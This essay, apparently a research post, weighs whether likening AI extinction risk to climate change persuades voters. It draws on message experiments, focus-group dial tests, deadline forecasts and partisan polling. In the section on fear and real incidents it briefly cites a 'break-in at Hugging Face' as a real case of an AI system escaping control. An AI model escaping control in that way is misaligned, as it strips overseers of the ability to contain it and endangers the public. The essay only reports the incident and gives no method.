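Climate campaigners have long told people that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. This message changes what people think scientists believe much more than it changes their own views. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues published a test of such messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The 97% message moved people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. It raised belief in climate change by about 0.1 or less, and worry by 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action.

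Campaigners can't honestly say that experts agree about the risk of extinction from AI, because AI researchers disagree widely about it. People who compare AI with climate change rely instead on the reputation of climate scientists. But if telling people about the consensus on climate barely changes their views on climate, mentioning it in an argument about AI probably won't change their views on AI much either.

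One reason to expect a larger effect is that people may not have made up their minds about AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help participants imagine how distant policy risks could affect them personally. Compared with reading an ordinary account, this shifted attitudes to science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54. Political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in views on science funding as in views on satellite cybersecurity, which suggests that views on science funding were more firmly established. Opinions on superintelligence may be closer to those on satellite cybersecurity, but the study didn't test AI risk, and its two topics differ in other ways that could explain the result.

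Whom people trust also matters. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. An appeal to climate scientists may well divide people in the same way.

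### Fear and real incidents

Engagious ran new groups in August, replacing the three executives' warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives. Conservatives still distrusted "more regulation" in general, but accepted specific measures such as an emergency off switch.

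This suggests that a real incident persuades people better than a famous name. The evidence is weak, because Engagious ran only a few focus groups and changed other parts of the message between rounds, such as adding an admission that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film. But the explanation is reasonable, and campaigners could cite real incidents instead of comparing AI risk with climate change. In 2018 they could point to hardly any harm from an AI system escaping control, so they needed analogies more than they do now.

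*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 participants in which stories about AI risk raised concern, and raised it more when they featured individual victims. The post recommends analogies that are easy to imagine. If that's right, climate change is an odd choice of analogy, since campaigners have spent decades trying to make it feel vivid. A photograph of dead fish in an acidified lake might work better, but the experiment didn't test analogies.

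Most experiments don't support the common belief in climate politics that fear generally backfires. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that constant doomsday messages produced denial and helplessness instead of the engagement campaigners had hoped for. But in 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Many of the studies concerned health, where people can act on their fear directly, for example by quitting smoking. People frightened by superintelligence can write to a politician, but that feels much less likely to remove the danger.

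A later experiment on climate can be used to support both sides. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages did the most to increase people's willingness to share information about climate change, raising it by about 12%. But none of the eleven approaches got people to do more of a tedious online task that paid for planting trees, and several led them to do less. Frightening posts about AI may likewise spread widely without leading many people to write to politicians.

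In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Participants saw sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last of the six themes. The researchers think this is because people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

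Most of the researchers work for campaign organisations, and they used the result to argue for a change of strategy. Their method only ranks the messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages put people off or merely persuaded them less than the others did. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. The survey also took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

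Still, other evidence suggests that believing in the danger is not enough to make people treat it as urgent. In a survey of 3,008 American voters that Jain describes in *NEW POLL*, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. But 25% of all voters thought this and did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought it and did. Comparing AI with climate change may help people accept that the danger is possible, but many already do.

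These experiments each showed people a message once or a few times, so they provide little evidence about fatigue after years of warnings. Gallup's long record is more useful. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about warming fell as low as 25% in 2011 and has since risen to 44%, even though frightening headlines have become much more common. Americans as a whole have not simply tired of the subject, but the parties differ widely.

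### Deadlines and thresholds

A deadline is easy to remember, but it gives opponents a date on which to call the warning false. According to Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), President Trump wrote on 21 September 2026 that the people now saying AI will kill us are the same ones who said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming. The slogan grew out of the IPCC's 2030 deadline for cutting emissions, but it was already a standard example of a failed prediction before that date.

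The best-known case is a tweet by the Swedish campaigner Greta Thunberg. In June 2018 she wrote that a top climate scientist had warned that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels over the next five years. She took the claim from an article about the Harvard chemist James Anderson, whose talk was mainly about the loss of Arctic ice. By early 2023 she had deleted the tweet, and critics shared copies of it as proof that she had predicted the end of the world that year.

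The tweet gave a deadline for ending fossil fuel use, not a date when people would die. Even read that way, the claim went far beyond what climate scientists expected. The distinction didn't stop the mockery either, and deleting the tweet let critics say she was hiding her mistake.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 forecasts made since 1970 that gave a date for climate catastrophe. By the end of 2020, 48 of those dates had passed. They warned that such forecasts damage trust in the underlying science. That is plausible, but a count of expired forecasts doesn't measure any loss of trust.

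Coxon's "by the end of the decade" is a riskier message than the twelve-year slogan because its date is for the disaster itself. He wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, but few of his critics will remember the "could", just as few remember the "unless" in Thunberg's tweet. The date is also close enough that most of his readers will be able to see whether the disaster happened. The scenario *AI 2027* even has a year in its title.

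When 2024 passed 1.5°C, climate campaigners could still say, accurately, that every fraction of a degree matters. AI campaigners whose predicted date has passed have no equivalent unit. They could say that every month of delay makes people safer, but nobody can measure how much. *Notes from the other existential risk* recommends spending less time on when human-level AI will arrive and more on preparations that would help whatever the date. This message would be harder to fit on a placard, but it would still apply after a predicted date had passed.

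Campaigners could instead tie a warning to what AI can do, for example by calling for a law before AI systems can design their successors without human help. A year of slow progress would not discredit such a warning, though people may disagree about whether a system has reached that point.

### How the parties divide

Americans became divided by party over global warming. In the late 1990s, about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* describes a study by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, which found that voters in each party had followed their own politicians. Big Think reported that worry rose further among Democrats after Al Gore, a Democrat, released his film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, while the great majority of Republicans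 remained unmoved.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of news coverage of climate change with opinion polls. They concluded that Republican voters had reacted against what Democratic politicians said more than they had followed Republican politicians. If so, a prominent Democrat who campaigns on AI could make Republicans less worried about it.

Opinion on AI has not split nearly as far. The first two rows of the table below come from Pew Research Center surveys, as reported by Puresource News and Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The other rows come, in order, from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence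 is developing too fast*, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are the main cause of warming (March 2026) | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| The US should do more about climate change (March 2026) | 87% | 31% | 56 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
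| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI development should pause (September 2026, by 2024 vote) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (October 2026) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction (October 2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 |

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans are on most of these questions, but the gaps are less than half as wide as those on climate. More Republicans want a pause in AI development than accept that humans are the main cause of global warming.

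The direction of the split has also changed. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). The two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had turned sharply against them while Republicans had grown more favourable (The Washington Times, 2026). Both changes fit the idea that people worry more about a technology when the other party is in power, though other events in those years could also explain them.

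Democrats' and Republicans' views on AI moved in the same direction in the first half of 2026. Between the two Annenberg surveys, held about four months apart, the share saying government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

In September Trump began telling his supporters that the danger from AI was a hoax. According to Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*, he called it "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam" and said that the same people were behind both. If voters follow their leaders on AI as they did on climate, the gap between left and right should now widen. We can't yet tell from the polls whether it has. In mid-September 43% of people who had voted for the left and 34% of those who had voted for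 the right said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so, a gap of 9 points. The October gap on extinction was 16 points, but that poll used a different question and sorted people by party instead of by vote.

Trump's claim that the same people are behind both warnings is mostly wrong about the leaders of the two causes. Schliesser is closer to the truth when he observes that the two groups of worriers barely overlap, and he adds that some of those most worried about AI are optimistic about solving climate change with technology. He also thinks the political labels, left-of-centre for climate and right-libertarian for AI, are not fully fixed. The polls support that, since the voters most worried about extinction from AI are now more often Democrats. In September Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both headlined a forum in Washington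 on controlling AI, which they would be unlikely to do for a carbon tax.

### Who might be won over and who might be lost

One argument for the comparison is that it makes AI risk easier to explain to people who already trust climate science. They accept that scientists can foresee a danger before most people feel it, that an industry may resist regulation, and that countries have to act together. Bregman's article, for example, addresses progressives who take warming seriously but dismiss superintelligence, and it might persuade them by showing an inconsistency in their views.

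But 80% of Democrats already think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The comparison could help more by persuading them to treat AI as a priority, but there AI has to compete with climate change itself. People in the Rethink Priorities survey often accepted that AI might be a problem but objected to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, though it adds that these people may still have been worried about AI and disagreed only with the ranking. A longtime climate campaigner could react the same way to hearing that AI is just as serious as climate change.

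The comparison has a more basic problem with conservatives. The vindicated-warning argument assumes that climate scientists were right, but only 21% of Republicans accept that humans are the main cause of warming, compared with 48% of Americans overall. For someone who thinks the climate alarm was a hoax, "AI is like climate change" is a reason to dismiss the AI alarm too, and Trump uses the comparison this way. A campaigner who makes it on television therefore risks dividing the parties on a question where they still partly agree.

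Acid rain may be a safer example for a conservative audience. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, proposed the American permit market, and both parties voted for it overwhelmingly. The example's main weakness is that many younger people have barely heard of acid rain, and some older people remember it as a false alarm.

The comparison might also make AI sound slow-moving, since people associate climate change with projections for 2100. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that even educated people already underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. But in the Rethink Priorities survey, several objectors called climate change the more immediate danger because it was already happening, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. For them, the comparison might make AI sound more immediate.

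An experiment could settle much of this, but it would have to be large. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

16 ÷ *d*²

If the comparison moves opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as the consensus message moved belief in climate change, an experiment needs 1,600 people in each group to detect this. Testing Democrats and Republicans separately, with and without the comparison, takes four groups, or 6,400 people. Researchers would also have to report results for each party, because the average can hide opposite effects. If the comparison raised worry by 0.1 among Democrats and lowered it by 0.1 among Republicans, the average effect in an evenly split sample would be zero.
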